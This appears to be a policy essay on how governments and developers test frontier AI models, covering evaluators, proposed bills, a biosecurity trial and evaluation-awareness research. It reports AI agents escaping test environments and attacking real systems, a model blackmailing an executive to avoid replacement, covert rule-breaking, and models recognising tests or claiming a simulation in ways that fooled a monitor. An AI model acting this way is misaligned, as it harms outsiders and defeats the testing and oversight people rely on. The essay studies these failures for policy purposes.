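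The first investigations may concern developer self-testing. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations into Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both had disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. Some lawyers think an exemption for research puts such tests outside the law. If they are right, the Commission would have less power over testing, when these accidents happened, than over the finished product.

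The United States has no equivalent law, but its government has still blocked models. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5. CAISI seems to have tested Mythos days earlier, but Transformer found that CAISI's work had little influence on what happened. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the threat of such controls has in effect turned the voluntary framework into a licensing system. The executive order expressly states that it does not create a licence, but companies presumably give more weight to the forced withdrawals in June.

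The White House accord of 29 September, which is also voluntary, requires Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters reported on 3 December that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until the end of January, so some auditors may start work before they know what to check. The companies also hire the auditors themselves, which creates the same conflict of interest as when a European carmaker chooses its own technical service.

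Members of Congress have proposed going much further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, each of which would create a Commerce Department regulator with the power to block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
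| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Places government evaluators inside AI companies and makes developers liable for some of their models' unintended actions |

Evaluators inside a company could watch its testing, including tests of versions that never reach the public. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps resident inspectors at American power plants, and moves them after some years so that they don't become too close to the operator. Staffing would be a problem for AI, because two evaluators at each of six companies would take up 12 of CAISI's roughly 30 people. Most of the draft's measures would also need 18 months to start.

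None of these proposals is law, and any bill this Congress has not passed by early January will lapse. A more modest proposal, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's existing work into law and raise its funding to $20 million, according to Transformer. That would make the center harder to abolish, but developers could still ignore it.

### Large developers and the public

Critics can point to these bodies' official purposes. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the American center is the industry's main point of contact in government. Its duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by other countries. In March, NIST (2026) put the spread of AI through the American economy first among the center's areas of focus. A body that promotes an industry has a reason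 to be careful in describing that industry's faults.

The companies benefit from the arrangement. Government specialists look for weaknesses in their models, apparently for free, and the developers can fix these before customers or hackers find them. If testing takes a quarter of the British institute's budget and it tests about 15 models a year, each test costs taxpayers around £1.1 million. Developers can also advertise their cooperation. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, which announced agreements with both governments, calls testing "essential to building trust and confidence" in advanced AI. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which it would be less likely to do if it feared CAISI's tests.

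Small developers get much less help. In *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI*, Scale AI, a private testing company, offered builders of all sizes access to tests that it was developing with the American institute. It is unclear how many took up the offer. Concentrating on the largest developers makes sense because their models are usually the most dangerous, but it means that the richest companies receive most of the help. The EU's facilities are more openly a subsidy to business, but they at least direct it to firms that might not otherwise be able to afford testing.

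Defenders slightly overstate their case when they reply that the government teams are the only outsiders who see these models before release. Private groups such as METR and Apollo Research also test some unreleased models, though at the developer's invitation. But governments have knowledge that private testers lack. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that only a government could properly check whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. The public also benefits when a developer fixes a flaw before release, whoever paid for the test.

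The British institute has the better record of finding such flaws. Transformer reviewed what OpenAI published about GPT-5.6 and what Anthropic published about Mythos and Fable. It found several vulnerabilities credited to the institute and none to CAISI. The institute has also published results that a developer would not have advertised. On 28 September it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through other people's software more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Customers could use that information to decide how much freedom to give the model.

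Americans get less from their own center, CAISI. Its recent public assessments are useful to anyone considering a Chinese model, and they include some scores for American models for comparison. But CAISI currently offers nothing for new American models like NHTSA's crash-test results, which are published by car name whether or not the manufacturer likes them. The White House plans to move three of the center's senior officials onto its own staff, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). ABC News reports that some critics expect this to mute findings the industry dislikes, while others hope it will bring the center more attention and money.

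Governments could end the subsidy by charging developers. Pooled fees would be easier to arrange for AI than for cars, because so few companies build frontier models. If six of them split the British institute's whole budget, each would pay £11 million, which they could easily afford. But the fees would have to be compulsory, or a company could stop paying after a bad result.

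## What controlled tests of AI models reveal and miss

No matter who pays for it, a test of an AI model is useful only if it helps people predict what the model will do elsewhere. A test track can measure a specified ability under fixed conditions, such as stopping for a dummy, but it is a poor guide to how often a car will go wrong in ordinary use. Controlled tests of AI models have much the same strength and weakness. AI models are also harder to test because they can often tell a test from real use.

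### Untrained people in a real laboratory

Biosecurity researchers worry that AI models could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. By mid-2025, leading models already outscored experts on written tests of biological knowledge, but it was unclear how much they would help a beginner do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that measured this.

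Researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone with a harmless virus on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no lessons in technique. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them. The researchers had registered in advance that their main measure would be the share of people who completed the three central tasks.

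| Completed all three central tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people in the internet-only group finished, compared with four in the AI group. These numbers are too small to rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet-only rate to 2.6 times that rate. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. A standard calculation suggests that an 80% chance would have required about 630 participants, four times as many as the trial had.

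The AI group did somewhat better on partial progress. In that group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and they took about six fewer days. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models of the time probably helped a little, but much less than experts had expected.

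A written test could not have shown this because it scores a model's answers to an expert's questions and leaves out the person using the model. The novices often didn't know what to ask, and they may not have recognised a bad answer. In the hardest task, the AI group placed its first orders sooner but got them right no more often, because the models frequently recommended the wrong materials. People who used the models more were no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, presumably because it's easier to copy a hand movement from a video than from a description.

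Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial. The Packard Foundation, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum funded it. The Forum is an industry body whose members include all three companies that supplied the models. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. The conflict of interest matters because a small effect benefits the Forum's members, but random assignment, blind assessment and registration in advance made the result hard to bias.

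The bigger weakness is the age of the results, which appeared six months after the last session. OpenAI and Anthropic had released newer models before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate, and today's models are far more capable. Nobody could repeat an eight-week laboratory trial for every release, but an annual trial of the newest models would be feasible.

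### How well models recognise a test

The models in the laboratory trial were answering real people's questions, so they had few signs that they were being tested. Most tests of AI models use scripted requests. Volkswagen's engineers had to program their software to detect laboratory tests, but a language model can learn to do something similar from its training, which includes a lot of text about tests.

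In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well AI models can tell tests from real use by showing them transcripts of both and asking which were which. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, while a simple human baseline scored 0.92.

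Models also mention tests without being asked. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13% of transcripts from an automated safety audit. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) summarises findings that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, often identified the precise purpose of tests that checked whether it behaved as its developers intended.

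A model may detect that it is being tested without fully revealing this in what it writes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to tell test prompts from ordinary ones. At the best layer of each model, the probe had an AUROC above 0.7, well above chance. The models may represent the idea of being tested, or the probe may be picking up a difference in style, such as the tidier wording of test questions. Even if a model does represent the idea, it may not act on it.

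Larger models also appear to be better at detecting tests. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that detection improved predictably with model size, following a power law, in models with up to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The improvement must eventually level off because accuracy can't exceed 100 percent, but future models may still recognize tests that current models don't. The trend is hard to track because studies use different measures. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) offers a common benchmark for frontier models.

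### What recognition does to the results

In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in charge of a fictional company's email. The model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. It blackmailed the executive 55.1% of the time when it wrote that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% when it wrote that it was in a test.

Suppose that a model misbehaves at rate b when it takes a situation for a test and at rate w when it doesn't, and that it recognises a share s of tests. The tester will then measure

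s × b + (1 − s) × w

With Anthropic's figures, a model that recognises 80% of tests would have a rate of about 16% in testing. If the same model mistakes 10% of real situations for tests, its rate in real use would be about 50%, roughly three times as high. Running the test more times would make the result more precise but would not correct this error. Neither figure is a forecast, because Anthropic designed the scenario to tempt the model.

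The difference between 55.1% and 6.5% doesn't prove that recognising the test caused the better behaviour. Perhaps the model was more careful in some runs, and so both behaved better and noticed that the story was contrived. OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research later found evidence that awareness of being tested does, by itself, reduce secret rule-breaking. After they trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules secretly, its rate of doing so fell from 13% to 0.4%, but some of that drop may have come from the model's awareness of being tested rather than from the training.

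Believing it is in a test can also make a model behave worse, because it may see no harm in attacking simulated systems. In several cyber tests in 2026, Anthropic's models acted on real systems while writing that they were in a simulation. Anthropic at first concluded that the models had believed this. The test instructions had said there was no internet access, and one model stopped as soon as it wrote that its surroundings were real. After a longer investigation, Anthropic revised its conclusion, at least for Mythos 5. Separate copies of that model were much more likely to identify the systems as real when shown the same evidence without the preceding task. Adding clues that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did little to change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

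Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. That seems the better explanation for Mythos 5, but if a model's statement that it's in a test can be an excuse, counting such statements is a poor way to measure whether models recognize tests. These statements can also mislead anyone who relies on the model's written reasoning to supervise it. One of Anthropic's automated monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real.

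### Long tasks, real tools and many users

Nothing in Anthropic's pre-release tests indicated that these incidents might happen. The company had never tried a cyber exercise with no permitted solution and a mix of signs of simulation and signs of reality. It has since built one. In it, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. The newer models did so only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. Because they were right about that, it's hard to tell how worrying the 30% is.

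A simpler difference is that tests are often shorter than real tasks. If a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of doing something improper at each step, a 20-step test will reveal it about 2% of the time, while a 1,000-step task will include at least one such action about 63% of the time. Anthropic's cyber incidents came from runs that lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure in a model trained to work for long periods. Pre-release tests had missed these failures, which appeared when a limited number of staff used the model. The company paused access and wrote new tests based on what had happened. Like road testing with a safety driver, this limited use worked because people were watching and could stop it.

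Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to make its tests more realistic by giving models open internet access, with some safety filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber exercise in July 2026.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
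| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went beyond its instructions in 21% of its runs, but that isn't its failure rate in ordinary use. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made it look impossible to complete the exercise without breaking the rules, and a single agent took most of the 19 actions in one sustained effort. The other five models had 44 clean runs, but by the 3/n rule, that record is still compatible with a failure rate of almost 7% for the group. AISI says it can't tell how likely such behaviour is in other conditions.

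Some of the agents also used what others had left behind, and at least one offered to cooperate. Testing one agent alone would have missed this, just as a track test of one robotaxi misses problems that involve a whole fleet. A thousand runs without a failure would put a model's failure rate below about 0.3%, but if its users gave it ten million tasks a day, that would still allow up to 30,000 failures a day.

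### When a test reaches the outside world

AISI's exercise revealed more because it was more realistic, but it also exposed outsiders to the test. Anthropic's cyber tests also exposed outsiders, although they should have been offline. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described more cases, in which Claude worked around restrictions and submitted sensitive forms on real websites, including some belonging to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considered these cases much less serious than the earlier ones and said they had minimal effects. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company nevertheless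 cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

OpenAI similarly said it was cutting off internet access during frontier model training after a series of incidents (Campbell, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, 23 October 2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes keeping models in sandboxes, or isolated computing environments, during research and monitoring them closely once staff use them. AISI no longer gives models open internet access by default in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

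### A shared facility or better walls

These failures give some support to the idea of a shared, isolated public proving ground for AI. All four of Anthropic's cyber incidents happened in tests that one outside partner had built. A specialised site would probably be better at isolating a powerful model than small testing firms are, and it's wasteful for each firm to learn how separately. A public site could also maintain a large imitation of the internet, with websites, email and simulated people, so that testers wouldn't have to choose between realism and safety. If something went wrong, the site's operator could publish an account without waiting for a company to do so.

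But a public operator does not guarantee containment. AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to revisit that judgement. It detected the problem through general security monitoring, then stopped every run within an hour. Its remedies are tighter network controls, monitoring during each run and better-designed exercises, none of which requires a new site.

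A facility that tested models just before release would also come too late for much of the danger, because developers run models constantly during training and internal use. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for cases like the ones it had found, and no facility of this kind could host work on that scale. The facility would also have to either hold copies of several companies' unreleased models, which would make it a major target for thieves, or connect to the developers' servers and give up complete isolation.

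The evidence therefore makes a stronger case for better isolation by developers and testers than for a public site. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. The test environment should have no internet access by default, and testers should confirm this before every evaluation. They should also check that the task can be solved, tell the model which actions are off limits, and have a monitor that can end a run. The rules are sensible, but Anthropic wrote them after the failures and decides whether its partners have followed them. An outside authority could inspect the arrangements at both developers and testing firms, as approval authorities do at carmakers' tracks.

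A shared site could still be worthwhile for a small number of tests, particularly cyber tests run by outsiders with the safeguards switched off. Its imitation internet would have to be very good, or models would recognise it. But a convincing imitation could teach models to expect realistic replicas, making them more likely to mistake the real internet for one. One of Anthropic's models spent a long time checking whether the internet it had reached was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica.
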